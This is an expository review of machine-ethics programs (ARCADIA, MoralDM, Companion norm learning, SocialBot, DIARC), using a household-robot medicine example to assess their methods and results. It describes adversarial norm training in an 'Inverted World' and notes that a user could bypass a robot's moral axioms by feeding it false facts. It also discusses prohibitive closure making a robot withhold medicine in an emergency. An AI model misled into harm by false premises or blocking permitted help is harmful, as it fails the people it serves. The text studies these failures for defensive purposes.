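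The priority is less clear for moral judgment, since a program can condemn someone else's theft without resisting anything itself. Self-control also helps a burglar ignore distractions as much as it helps a nurse. And the agent needs some standard before it can tell a temptation from a good reason to change its mind. If Ben collapses while the robot is tidying the table, for example, the robot has a good reason to stop tidying.

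In the model, Bello and Bridewell supplied that standard. According to Hajdas, they hard-coded the detection of conflict between actions, so the agent did not work out for itself that picking up the yellow key was incompatible with what it should be doing. They also assigned the keys their moral status, and swapping the labels would make the same behaviour a failure. The architecture's contribution was to keep the agent on course once it had the conflict and the standard.

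Even that contribution is hard to measure from one successful run, because an agent with no interest in the yellow key would also walk past it without exercising self-control. Bello and Bridewell plan to develop a more robust representation of desires, which would help show that the agent had something to resist. Further tests could vary how attractive the key is and disable the control mechanism. If the agent gave in to stronger temptations more often, and gave in most often without the mechanism, that would be a reason to credit ARCADIA with the restraint. Hajdas reports no formal validation of this kind and notes that Bello and Bridewell describe the model as simplified and incomplete.

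## Companion: judging dilemmas by analogy

Ken Forbus and his group at Northwestern University developed Companion, which treats analogy as one of the mind's core abilities. It has separate components for understanding language, retrieving similar cases and solving problems. They share a vocabulary of over 110,000 concepts, according to Blass and Forbus in *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning*. The concepts come from Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in formal logic.

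The group's program for moral dilemmas, MoralDM, dates from 2008 and uses the same theory of analogy, language system and source of concepts. It judges a new dilemma partly by rules and partly by comparing it with dilemmas it has already solved. If the comparison works, an agent can judge a case that no one has written a rule for.

### Structure mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people draw analogies by matching the relations in two situations more than the objects. Forbus and his colleagues turned this theory, called *structure mapping*, into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. Its input is a *base*, which is usually familiar, and a *target*, which is new, both described in formal statements.

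Suppose the base is a story in which Ben takes Anna's painkillers without asking. Anna then has none when she needs them, which makes the taking wrong. In the target, a hiker takes a friend's water-purifying tablets without asking, and the friend has none when she needs them. The engine pairs Ben with the hiker, Anna with the friend and the painkillers with the tablets, because the members of each pair have the same role in the same relations. It ranks matches that preserve connected structure, such as one event causing another, above matches between isolated facts.

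One statement in the base, that the taking was wrong, has no match yet. The engine copies it across as a *candidate inference* that taking the tablets was wrong too. This is only a conjecture. If the friend had said in advance that anyone could use her tablets, the engine might still propose the same inference, and something else would have to reject it.

### A convoy and two refugee camps

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) follows one dilemma through the whole program. The dilemma comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. A food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Ordering it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended to let the convoy continue to the first camp.

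MoralDM first needs a formal description of the dilemma. A researcher rewrites the story in simplified English, and the language system parses each sentence and lists possible meanings where the wording is ambiguous. The researcher picks the right ones. In the resulting description, giving the order leads to 1,000 people being rescued and 100 dying, while doing nothing leads to the deaths of the 1,000.

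The researchers wanted to avoid *tailorability*, the risk that someone writing a description by hand will shape it to produce the right answer. A general parser and a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts, most of them written for other purposes, reduce that risk. Some risk remains because a person still rewrites the story and chooses among its possible meanings.

### Sacred values and a coarse balance

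MoralDM next looks for *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for anything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock defined them as values that a moral community considers too important to compare with ordinary ones. Other researchers call them protected values. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca argued that they concern actions more than outcomes, so people who hold them pay less attention to numbers. Someone for whom life is sacred may think that causing 100 deaths is as wrong as causing 1,000.

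In the program, a sacred value is a stored fact. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, his doctoral dissertation, prints the one for this dilemma:

```
(SacredValue Person Dying)
```

An option involves a sacred value if one of its consequences fits such a fact. Here both options do.

The program then works out a utility for each option. Giving the order saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a total of 900. Doing nothing gets −900. To compare these totals, MoralDM borrows *order-of-magnitude reasoning* from engineering, which works like a coarse balance that cannot register small differences. The comparison depends on a number k between 0 and 1:

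- A and B are *close* if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- They are *distant* if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).
- A third relation, *greater than*, covers cases in between.

A higher k makes the program less sensitive to quantity. k starts at 1 − |A|/|B|. A sacred value then raises it by ε, and the absence of one lowers it. The causal structure of the dilemma can also raise or lower it. In the convoy case, k starts at 0 because the two totals are equally large. Dehghani and his colleagues give ε as 1, which raises k to 1, and they report that 900 and −900 then count as close.

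The printed formulas do not give that result. They define ε as k/(1 − k) for small k, which is 0 when k is 0. Even with k at 1, the totals differ by 1,800, which is more than 900, so they would count as distant and MoralDM would send the convoy under its rules. The program must have computed something other than the printed formulas.

The starting value of k causes a more serious problem. If the two utilities are 90 and 100, k starts at 0.1, and the difference of 10 is exactly 0.1 × 100, on the border between close and distant. If they are 1 and 1,000, k starts at 0.999, and the difference is again exactly on the border. Raising k therefore makes any two positive utilities count as close. This makes the program's insensitivity to quantity all or nothing, whereas the psychologists claimed only that sacred values make people *less* sensitive.

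### Rules and precedents

Two modules now work on the dilemma in parallel. The first applies rules:

- If no sacred value is involved, choose the option with the highest utility.
- If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are close, choose the option that does not violate it.
- If a sacred value is involved but the utilities are distant, choose the option with the highest utility.

The second rule applies to the convoy. Although people die either way, MoralDM treats only the order as a violation, so it chooses to do nothing.

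The other module searches for precedents. Dehghani and colleagues use a dilemma about a road-safety programme that saves 50 lives a year. Moving its money to another area would save 200 lives there, but the 50 would be lost. Suppose MoralDM has already decided to leave the money where it is. The Structure-Mapping Engine aligns moving the money with diverting the convoy, and aligns the options of doing nothing in the two cases. The candidate inference is not to divert the convoy.

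MoralDM accepts the inference only if the two cases are similar enough and their utilities stand in the same relation, here "close". If several precedents pass these tests, MoralDM chooses the option with the most support. It then compares this answer with the one from the rules. If only one module has an answer, MoralDM uses it. If the two disagree, the 2008 version follows the rules, while the version in Dehghani's dissertation lets a very similar precedent override them. MoralDM can then store the solved dilemma as a precedent for later ones.

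The causal structure matters most in another pair of dilemmas, from a 2007 study by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. A bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests. In one version, someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. People accept the first action more readily than the second, although the numbers are the same. Under the dissertation's procedure, MoralDM gives more weight to numbers when the action moves the threat than when it moves the victim, so it can judge the first action acceptable and the second unacceptable.

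### Matching the majority

Dehghani and colleagues ran two sets of dilemmas and counted a decision as correct if it matched the answer participants gave in the original study.

| Correct decisions | 8 dilemmas from both studies | 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 8 | 8 |
| Analogy alone | 5 | 11 |
| MoralDM as a whole | 8 | 11 |

The sets of scenarios overlap. In *MoralDM*, another paper on the same program, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues give the total as 15 matches out of 16 distinct scenarios.

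One dilemma in the second set concerned Israeli settlements. The program had no rule saying that the land could be sacred to anyone, but it reached the participants' answer by analogy with cases such as one about a nature reserve. In all, precedents supplied three answers that the rules could not.

However, the high scores are less impressive than they look. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, set aside all but eight of the group's dilemmas because the correct answer to the others was always "do nothing". If those included Ritov and Baron's twelve, a program that always chose to do nothing would have scored 12, one more than MoralDM. The language system also failed on eight of the twelve, so the researchers encoded those by hand. Dehghani chose the similarity threshold by trying values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four dilemmas from his own test set, and 0.45 worked best.

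A third experiment measured how the analogy module improved with experience. Dehghani and colleagues built all 254 possible libraries of one to seven cases from the first eight dilemmas, and tested each on the dilemmas it did not contain. As libraries grew, the module answered correctly more often and failed to answer less often. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

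### What changed with Iranian participants

MoralDM can represent a different culture if a researcher gives it different sacred values. For example, nature is sacred to the Menominee, a Native American people, but not in the same way to their European American neighbours. In his dissertation, Dehghani tested whether changing the sacred values was enough by giving four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran.

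In the convoy dilemma, 67% of the Iranian participants regarded human life as sacred. MoralDM's rules predict that such people will leave the convoy alone, but 79% of them chose to divert it. Many said sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. Dehghani concluded that they were not simply maximising utility, because they still considered the lives sacred. He added a rule that chooses the sacrifice if the culture regards it as moral, and MoralDM then matched the Iranian majority's choice in all four dilemmas.

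He wrote the rule after seeing the answers and tested it on the same dilemmas. The result shows that MoralDM can represent this cultural difference, but not that it could have predicted it. The new rule also picks the option with the highest utility, so its verdicts match a utilitarian's. Only the participants' explanations support treating it as a separate kind of reasoning.

Dehghani then asked whether people judge new situations by analogy with stories from their own culture. In one Iranian story, the champion wrestler Pourya Vali overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win, so that he can buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali loses on purpose. Dehghani gave 364 Iranians and 48 American students only variants of this story, without the ending, and asked what the hero should do.

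One variant changed the surface of the story, replacing wrestling with table tennis and the house with a wedding. Another kept the wrestling but changed the reason for the sacrifice, so that the mother wanted expensive clothes for herself. Among Iranians, 83% said the hero should lose in the first variant and 65% in the second. At most 7% of the Americans said so in any variant.

This fits the idea that an analogy depends on shared relations, but a simpler explanation is that expensive clothes are a poor reason to throw a match, whether or not someone knows the story of Pourya Vali. The American results can't show which explanation is right, because so few Americans chose to lose in any variant that the figure had little room to fall. In a variant that changed both surface and structure, 82% of Iranians chose to lose, which also went against the prediction. Dehghani suspects that this variant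 reminded them of other stories about sacrifice.

The results were clearer for a story about a farmer who risks his life to stop a train. Iranian children all read the same version in their third-grade schoolbook. Among the Iranian participants, 83% chose the risk when only the story's surface changed, 56% when its structure changed and 47% when both did. Among the Americans, the share ranged from 37% to 48%, with no significant differences.

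To simulate these findings, Dehghani added the Iranian stories to MoralDM's memory. When only surface details differed, the program followed the story's example and chose the sacrifice. When the structure differed, it rejected the analogy because the hero's intention no longer had the same moral value, and it fell back on the option that benefited him most. The program thus reproduces the direction of the change. But most Iranians still wanted the wrestler to lose when his opponent's mother wanted clothes, so MoralDM's answer in that case would be wrong by the majority standard of the earlier experiments.

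### Do generalisations beat single cases?

The original MoralDM compares each new dilemma with every solved one, which would take far too long if it remembered as many cases as a person does. Blass and Forbus replaced this search with a two-stage model of human memory. The first stage quickly compares which concepts occur in each case, ignoring how they are connected. The second runs the Structure-Mapping Engine on the best candidates, up to three of them.

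The shortcut has a drawback. The two bomb dilemmas contain almost the same concepts but have opposite answers, so each is likely to bring the other to mind. Blass and Forbus tried to overcome this with generalisations, which a program called SAGE builds as follows:

1. A solved case arrives, and SAGE retrieves the most similar item in memory.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, SAGE merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new case separately.
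3. The merged record keeps the facts from both cases but replaces differing people and objects with abstract placeholders.
4. Each fact gets a probability, which is the share of the merged cases in which it was true.
5. In later comparisons, the program ignores facts whose probability is below a cutoff.

Suppose SAGE merges three cases in which someone was right to leave another person's medicine alone: painkillers on a kitchen table, an inhaler in a car and eye drops in a bag. "Belongs to someone else" and "the owner has not agreed" were true in all three, so each has a probability of 1. "Is on a kitchen table" was true in one, so its probability is one third. If the cutoff is one half, SAGE ignores that fact.

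Blass and Forbus tested this on eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich's study, arranged in four pairs like the two about the bomb. In each pair, people found the action acceptable in one dilemma and unacceptable in the other. Every dilemma therefore had three others with the same answer and four with the opposite answer, including the other one in its pair. They tested each dilemma with libraries made from every combination of the other seven.

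| What the program searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generalisations only | The same as an exhaustive search at every library size, and 100% with seven solved cases |
| Generalisations and single cases | 100% with seven, but with more rejected matches along the way |
| Single cases only | Nearly 100% with four, then down to 75% with seven |

The methods did about equally well with up to four solved cases, but with five to seven, generalisations alone did significantly better than the other two. In the supplement to their paper, Blass and Forbus explain that single cases did worse as the library grew because retrieval returns at most three cases and can be repeated only once, so the four misleading cases can keep a good one from being retrieved. They expect accuracy to rise steadily with much larger libraries.

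The advantage is plausible, but it rests on only eight dilemmas. With seven solved cases, each dilemma can be tested only once, against the other seven, so the gap between 75% and 100% is two dilemmas. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary.

The program also had a lot of help. Before accepting an inference, it checked for contradictions with the facts it had about the new dilemma. In this experiment, the check ruled out wrong answers, so the program either answered correctly or gave no answer. Those facts included whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which hand-written rules had already determined. Each solved case also came with a justification that listed the same facts.

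Blass and Forbus say that the program followed the *principle of double effect* without being given it. This principle permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. The program had to find which solved cases matched the new one, but it did not have to work out whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Blass and Forbus suggest that a program might eventually learn to make this distinction by generalising too.

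### The medicine norm, by rule and by precedent

A modeller could give MoralDM the medicine norm as a sacred value:

```
(SacredValue Medicine TakingWithoutConsent)
```

This covers the behaviour and part of the context, but has no place for the emergency exception. The rule Dehghani prints for the convoy could make an emergency worse, because a system following it does nothing when doing nothing would sacrifice something sacred and the utilities are close. If Ben will die without Anna's medicine, a system with only that rule would not take the bottle.

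Precedents suit the norm better. The modeller could supply several cases in which leaving the medicine alone was right, and several emergencies in which taking it was right. SAGE might then form one generalisation from each set. A case about a neighbour's inhaler would fit the first generalisation without a new rule, as long as its description recorded who owned the inhaler, whether the owner had agreed and whether anyone was in danger. However, the boundary of the exception would depend on the stored cases and the similarity scores, so nobody could find it in a single statement. If the household changed its mind about the norm, someone would have to replace the cases.

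MoralDM would also have trouble with Ben's ordinary headache, where the best option is to ask Anna. Its dilemmas offer two options, usually to act or to do nothing, and it cannot generate a third. It also draws each analogy from a single precedent, so it cannot combine the point about ownership from one case with the point about danger from another. Blass and Forbus later built a Companion system that chains analogies, adding the conclusions of one to the description before looking for the next. They used it on a handful of everyday questions about cause and effect, and gaps in its vocabulary and grammar were the main reason they could not test it on more.

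Neither form of MoralDM has a norm that it can state. A researcher can inspect the program's reasoning and find the sacred value or precedent behind a decision, but the program outputs only a choice. It has no record that an action is forbidden or of who forbids it. Its cultural content comes from the values and stories that a researcher loads, so a MoralDM with Iranian stories does not represent that Iranians tell them or that other people might disagree.

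There is no agreement on whose values to load. In their supplement, Blass and Forbus imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a child or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that the car should do what the passenger would want. But the child's parents would object, and a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense is a demand that a whole community makes. To represent such demands, Forbus's group later gave Companion explicit records called norm frames.

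## Companion: learning norms from what people say

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) introduced *norm frames*, which Companion fills in from sentences like "You should not eat on the bus." Most of the group's later work deals with conflicting advice, bad advice, and people who change their minds.

### Four slots

A norm frame has a slot for each of these:

- *Behaviour*: the action that the norm is about.
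- *Context*: the circumstances in which it applies.
- *Evaluation*: whether the action is obligatory, optional or impermissible.
- *Prevalence*: how often people do it, on a scale from "never" to "continuously".

A frame must have a behaviour and at least one of the last two slots, so the program can learn that people often do something even if it doesn't know whether they should. The evaluation can also be vague. "Permissible" covers obligatory and optional actions, and "omissible" covers optional and impermissible ones.

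The last two slots separate injunctive norms from descriptive ones. Olson and Forbus count a frame as an injunctive norm if its evaluation is obligatory or impermissible, and as a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously". Malle and colleagues count something as a norm only if it is both injunctive and descriptive. Olson and Forbus give the example of cheating, which most people condemn although it is common. After reading "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", their program records both without treating them as a contradiction.

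In 2021 the context slot could hold only a kind of place, such as a library or a bus. A later version accepts combinations of statements with variables, which the medicine norm needs:

```
(isa medicine-norm Norm)
(behavior medicine-norm
   (and (isa ?take TakingWithoutConsent)
        (doneBy ?take ?agent)
        (objectTaken ?take ?med)))
(context medicine-norm
   (and (isa ?med Medicine)
        (ownedBy ?med ?owner)
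        (different ?owner ?agent)))
(evaluation medicine-norm Impermissible)
(prevalence medicine-norm Rarely)
```

Terms that begin with a question mark are variables, so the agent could be Ben as well as the robot. The emergency exception needs a second frame with the same behaviour, an emergency in its context and the evaluation "optional". In an emergency both frames apply, and they do not determine which prevails. Companion can also store each person's beliefs in their own compartment, called a *microtheory*, which keeps Anna's norms separate from Ben's.

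By definition, only common behaviour counts as a descriptive norm, so the fact that people rarely take one another's medicine does not qualify. The modeller would have to add a frame for the opposite behaviour, asking first, and mark it as common.

### From a sentence to a frame

Companion first parses the sentence, then looks for wording that introduces a norm. "Should", "must" or a plain command marks a behaviour as obligatory, "can" or "may" marks it as optional, and "should not" or "do not" marks it as impermissible. Words like "often" and "rarely" fill the prevalence slot. It then looks for the behaviour and, if the sentence has one, a context.

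Expectations about norms help the program interpret ambiguous words. "Run" can describe water as well as people, but a norm has to be about something people do, so the program ignores the water meaning in "You can run in the park." Reading "can" as optional also depends on the assumption that someone giving instructions would normally use a stronger word for an action they thought was obligatory.

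### Combining conflicting testimony

Olson and Forbus combine statements from several people using *Dempster–Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence that researchers had already applied to norm learning for robots. The theory starts from a question with a fixed list of answers, only one of which can be true. Here the question is whether a community regards a behaviour as obligatory, optional or impermissible.

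Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the three answers. Dempster–Shafer theory divides it among *sets* of answers. The share that a set receives is its *mass*, m. Mass on the set {optional, impermissible} supports "one of these two" without favouring either, and mass on all three answers together represents ignorance. Two numbers then describe the support for any set A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B contained in A

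Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over every set B that overlaps A

Bel, the *belief* in A, is the total evidence that directly supports A, and Pl, its *plausibility*, is the total evidence that does not contradict A. The difference between them measures how much the agent does not know about A.

Suppose Anna tells the robot, "Do not take medicine without asking." The 2021 program assigns 0.9 to {impermissible} and leaves 0.1 on the full set, because it never treats a speaker as fully reliable. For the claim that taking medicine without asking is impermissible, belief is 0.9 and plausibility is 1. The program accepts an answer if the average of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here the average is 0.95, so one statement is enough.

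Ben then tells the robot, "You can take medicine without asking," which puts 0.9 on {optional}. Dempster's rule combines the two sources:

m(C) = Σ<sub>A∩B=C</sub> m<sub>1</sub>(A) m<sub>2</sub>(B) / (1 − K)

The rule multiplies each of Anna's masses by each of Ben's and assigns the product to the answers their two sets share. K is the sum of the products for which the two sets share no answers.

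| | Ben: optional (0.9) | Ben: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: impermissible (0.9)** | Contradiction, 0.81 | Impermissible, 0.09 |
| **Anna: no information (0.1)** | Optional, 0.09 | Any answer, 0.01 |

K is 0.81. Dividing the other products by 0.19 gives 0.47 for impermissible, 0.47 for optional and 0.05 for any answer. The average of belief and plausibility is now 0.5 for both impermissible and optional, so the robot accepts neither. It still accepts that taking the medicine is not obligatory, because Anna and Ben agree on that.

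A later version of the theory lets reliability vary between speakers. If the robot suspects that Ben is only saying this because his head hurts, it might give his statement a mass of 0.3. The combined masses are then 0.86 for impermissible, 0.04 for optional and 0.10 for any answer. The average for impermissible is 0.91, so the robot accepts Anna's norm. The listener estimates a speaker's reliability from how often it would state its own true beliefs in the speaker's position, but a new robot has no such experience to draw on.

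### Why not ordinary probability?

Olson and Forbus say the theory's most obvious advantage is that it does not require prior probabilities. Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for each answer, and it is unclear where a robot would get those probabilities for a community's norms. Nobody can observe other people's beliefs repeatedly and count the results, as a gambler can with dice.

The theory also distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence, and can represent ambiguous evidence. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on a first visit to an American steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. This suggests that throwing shells is either obligatory or optional, but doesn't indicate which.

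These advantages hardly matter in the 2021 program, because every statement it accepts names a single evaluation. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the theory is close to ordinary probability in this case. Someone using Bayes' rule could start with equal probabilities for the three answers and treat each statement as ten times more likely if it is true. After hearing Anna and Ben, they would give about 48% to impermissible, 48% to optional and 5% to obligatory, which is nearly the same result.

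A bigger problem is that the program treats each statement as new evidence. If Ben makes his claim twice and Anna makes hers once, the average for optional rises to 0.91, and the robot accepts Ben's view only because he repeated himself. The program also gives everyone the same authority. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, a bus driver and a sign permit eating on the bus, two friends advise against it and a stranger recommends it, and the program gives the driver's word no more weight than the stranger's.

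### Testing the lessons

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 235 sentences, of which 100 introduced norms, half injunctive and half descriptive. They wrote some of these themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The other 135 sentences introduced no norm. Some came from simplified Wikipedia articles, and others were near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library." The program built frames for all 100 norm sentences and, by mistake, for four of the others. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed norms and false alarms, was 0.98.

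When they then asked the program about what it had learned, it correctly answered all 47 questions about evaluation and all 47 about prevalence. This shows that it can recall both kinds of norm without confusing them. But the sentences were short and followed patterns the rules were written to recognise, and the questions used a fixed wording. Anna might express the same norm by saying, "I wish people would leave my pills alone", and this test gives no reason to think that Companion would recognise the norm in that sentence.

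### Five axioms and an inverted world

A program that learns only from testimony will adopt whatever norms its teachers have. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tried to prevent this by giving Companion five axioms that no testimony can change. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and unfairness. The fifth is an obligation to help.

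Two rules of deontic logic extend the axioms to particular actions:

- If x implies y and y is impermissible, then x is impermissible.
- If x implies y and x is obligatory, then y is obligatory.

The first rule extends a prohibition on a general kind of action to its specific forms. In the researchers' example, the program evaluates kicking a dog by setting up a temporary scene in which someone kicks a dog, then looking for anything in the scene that matches an axiom. Its background knowledge includes that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. The scene therefore implies harm, so kicking a dog is impermissible. The program treats this conclusion as *knowledge* and anything it has learned from testimony as *belief*. Knowledge always takes priority, so the program will keep rejecting the action however many people recommend it.

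The axioms should not prevent the program from learning harmless customs. To test for both, Olson and Forbus used a questionnaire from research on moral development. Psychologists such as Elliot Turiel distinguish moral rules, which concern matters such as harm and rights and do not depend on anyone's approval, from conventions, which depend on agreement. A child who hits his brother breaks a moral rule, while a boy who enters the girls' bathroom breaks a convention. Researchers describe such a transgression and ask whether it is all right, why it is bad, and whether it would become all right if an authority approved of it.

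Olson and Forbus collected 133 transgressions from earlier studies, of which 109 were distinct (34 moral and 75 conventional). They trained the program in an "Inverted World", where every evaluation was reversed, so that people must hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. They then asked the program whether each action was permissible and why, and compared it with an otherwise similar program that had no axioms.

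| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly despite the training | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The right response to the conventional cases was to go along with the Inverted World. The program with axioms refused only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which its background knowledge connected with harm. It got 28 moral cases right, and in 26 of them it also gave the expected axiom as its reason.

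Almost all of this success came from the prohibitions. The program resisted the training in all 27 cases that fell under a prohibition, but in only one of the seven that fell under the duty to help. The second rule explains the difference. If sharing were obligatory, helping would be too, because sharing is a way of helping. But a duty to help does not imply a duty to share, since a person can help in other ways. The program therefore had no basis for rejecting its teachers' claim that people should not help someone who is injured.

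The test doesn't show that the axioms are as powerful as the comparison suggests. The program without axioms was bound to fail, because it had received only inverted evaluations of those actions. The program with axioms could succeed only where its background knowledge linked an action to an axiom, and the researchers added missing concepts for the axioms by hand. The researchers also changed the label to fit the axioms where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional. The results do show that prohibitions can override bad testimony when the program has the necessary knowledge.

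Ben could also use that knowledge to get around the defence. He may be unable to persuade the robot that harm is good, but he could tell it that Anna's tablets are sweets and that she has plenty more.

### Who chooses the axioms?

People disagree about moral principles, and somebody has to decide which ones a robot will never give up. Olson and Forbus reply that the first principles of morality are universal and can be known without learning them from any society. They hold that some acts are wrong whatever a society believes, so a society's moral beliefs can be mistaken. They want their theory to condemn a group that regards suicide bombing as a duty. They also discuss a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They would accept this as a convention but not as a moral rule. Their position is stronger than MoralDM's, in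 which sacred values can differ between cultures.

The second example counts against them. Someone who holds the Brahman belief already accepts their axiom against harm, but disagrees with them about whether there is a soul to be harmed. Choosing universal axioms is therefore not enough, because somebody also has to choose the facts. Even if some moral principles are universal, these five may be the wrong ones, or too few.

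A more practical reply is that leaving out the axioms is also a choice, and the robot would then get its values from whoever talks to it most. In the Inverted World, those people approved of killing and stealing.

The axioms also have no exceptions. Suppose Ben will die without Anna's medicine. Taking the medicine hinders her access to a resource, so the robot would conclude that taking it is impermissible. Olson and Forbus discuss a similar case, in which a surgeon has to cut a patient in order to cure them. They welcome the resulting contradiction because it reveals a moral dilemma, which the program might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. But the robot may not detect the dilemma in Ben's case, because its duty to help does not imply a duty to take Anna's medicine. It would derive only the prohibition.

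### When Anna changes her mind

Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the statements arrive in. That makes sense for a survey of a community, but not for one person who changes her mind, since her latest statement usually replaces her earlier ones. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) deals with the case of a person who changes her mind.

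Their calculus keeps a dated record of everything a person has said about norms and infers her current beliefs from it. As in the 2023 work, prohibitions carry over to more specific actions and obligations to more general ones. But a later statement that contradicts one of these inferences can block it. The earlier statement stays in the record, so the program does not have to rewrite its norms whenever someone adds an exception.

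Suppose Anna says on Monday, "Do not take my medicine," and on Wednesday, "You may take my painkillers."

1. From Monday's statement, the robot infers that it must not take her painkillers or her inhaler, since both are medicine.
2. Wednesday's statement makes taking the painkillers optional, and therefore not impermissible.
3. This contradicts the inference about the painkillers and came later, so it blocks that inference.
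4. Nothing contradicts the inference about the inhaler, which remains off limits.

If Anna makes the same two statements in the opposite order, the ban comes last. Because it covers all her medicine, it cancels the earlier permission, and the robot must leave the painkillers alone too.

Designers of multi-agent systems often use a different principle, that the most specific norm takes precedence. Olson and colleagues call this a red herring, arguing that it gives the right answer only when the norms do not really conflict. For example, "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, because a person can obey both by cooking something else. Similarly, the robot can obey both "Bring Ben a painkiller" and "Do not take Anna's medicine" by going to the shared cupboard.

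The medicine norm suggests that specificity still matters when two norms differ only in context. Suppose Anna tells the robot, "In an emergency, you may take my medicine without asking." A week later, annoyed about a missing tablet, she says, "Do not take my medicine without asking." Both statements concern the same behaviour, so the later one overrides the earlier one wherever both apply, including in an emergency. Anna probably did not mean to cancel the exception, and most listeners would assume that it still applied. The calculus preserves the exception only if she states it after the ban.

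A general duty to help would not solve the problem. Taking Anna's medicine only sometimes helps, and there are many other ways to help, so the two norms only partly overlap. In such cases the calculus always favours the prohibition, whichever norm came first. A Soar agent that both required and prohibited the action would get stuck, while an agent using this calculus would decide to leave the medicine where it was.

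Olson and colleagues support the calculus with twelve theorems about how it resolves different conflicts, which establish that the rules have the intended consequences. Testing whether listeners interpret changing instructions in the same way would require an experiment with people.

### One theory for a person, another for a group

*A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson's doctoral dissertation (2025), combines these pieces. The agent uses the calculus to infer what one person believes, the belief functions to infer what a population believes, and the axioms to determine which of those norms to adopt. The dissertation also sets out six requirements for learning a population's norms, including that the order of the evidence should not matter, and proves that the belief functions meet them. It then describes an implementation in Companion and three experiments.

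Olson admits the theories for individuals and for populations ought to be combined, but does not yet know how. A household robot would need both, because Anna may change her mind while Ben continues to disagree with her. The robot could use the calculus to work out each person's current view, then use Dempster's rule to combine one view per person. That would keep Ben from outweighing Anna by repeating himself, but it would not determine whose opinion about Anna's medicine should count for more.

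### Checking a plan before acting

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) made Companion's planner check what people have said about norms before it acts. They released the work, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, as a preprint in May 2026, before peer review.

A plan in Companion lists actions and the preconditions for carrying them out. The researchers add the precondition that the person concerned believes the action is permissible in the current situation. If the program cannot prove this, it does not carry out the plan.

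The program also needs a default for actions that nobody has mentioned. *Prohibitive closure* forbids everything that nobody has permitted, which suits private information, while *permissive closure* allows everything that nobody has forbidden, which suits walking or sitting down. The medicine norm calls for prohibitive closure, so the robot would leave every bottle alone until its owner gave permission, even in an emergency if nobody had stated that exception.

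The new rules also allow stronger conclusions from permissions than the 2024 calculus did. Permission for a general action now covers all its specific forms, unless a prohibition applies. If someone tells the program, "You may share my medical records", it can infer that it may share their prescriptions. This is convenient but risky with medicine, because "You may take my painkillers" would also cover taking the whole bottle, which is one way of taking them.

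In this design, norms can only block actions that the robot is already considering. If Anna says, "You must give Ben my medicine if he collapses", the program treats her instruction as a permission. Giving Ben the medicine would then pass the check, but the robot would still need some other reason to consider doing it.

### SocialBot

Olson and colleagues tested the planner with SocialBot, a Companion agent that talks to people on Microsoft Teams. Users can tell it what they like and who may know, and can ask about other people's preferences. If Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences and then checks whether Karli believes it is permissible to share them with Jan. If not, it replies, "Sorry I can't say."

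Collecting enough real conversations would have taken a long time, so the researchers constructed 1,536 short dialogues. In one of them, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then adds that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." The permission applies to juice, whoever is asking, and the ban applies to any drink when Socrates is asking. Because the two overlap only in part, the ban prevails.

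SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 dialogues. The researchers report that this is significantly better than picking one of five possible answers at random, but a program that follows fixed rules should easily beat chance. The perfect score mainly confirms that the language system and the rules work together as intended on simple sentences. The researchers also decided for themselves which answers were correct, and a human listener might well have thought that Plato had just given permission to tell Socrates about the juice.

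The test involved only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and each decision depended on one person's norms. Olson and colleagues say that their approach cannot yet weigh the norms of several people. A system using it could follow Anna's wishes about her medicine, but could not take account of what the rest of the household thinks.

The test also did not require SocialBot to explain its refusals. SocialBot stores the norm behind "I can't say" under Plato's name, with the time he stated it, so it has the information it would need to tell Socrates why it refused, though Plato might not want it to.

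## DIARC: a robot that refuses orders on moral grounds

DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), an architecture for robots from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, includes a procedure for refusing spoken orders and giving a reason. The only thing SocialBot can refuse to do is pass on information. A robot that moves around a building on people's orders may have to refuse other actions too, and whoever gave the order will want to know why.

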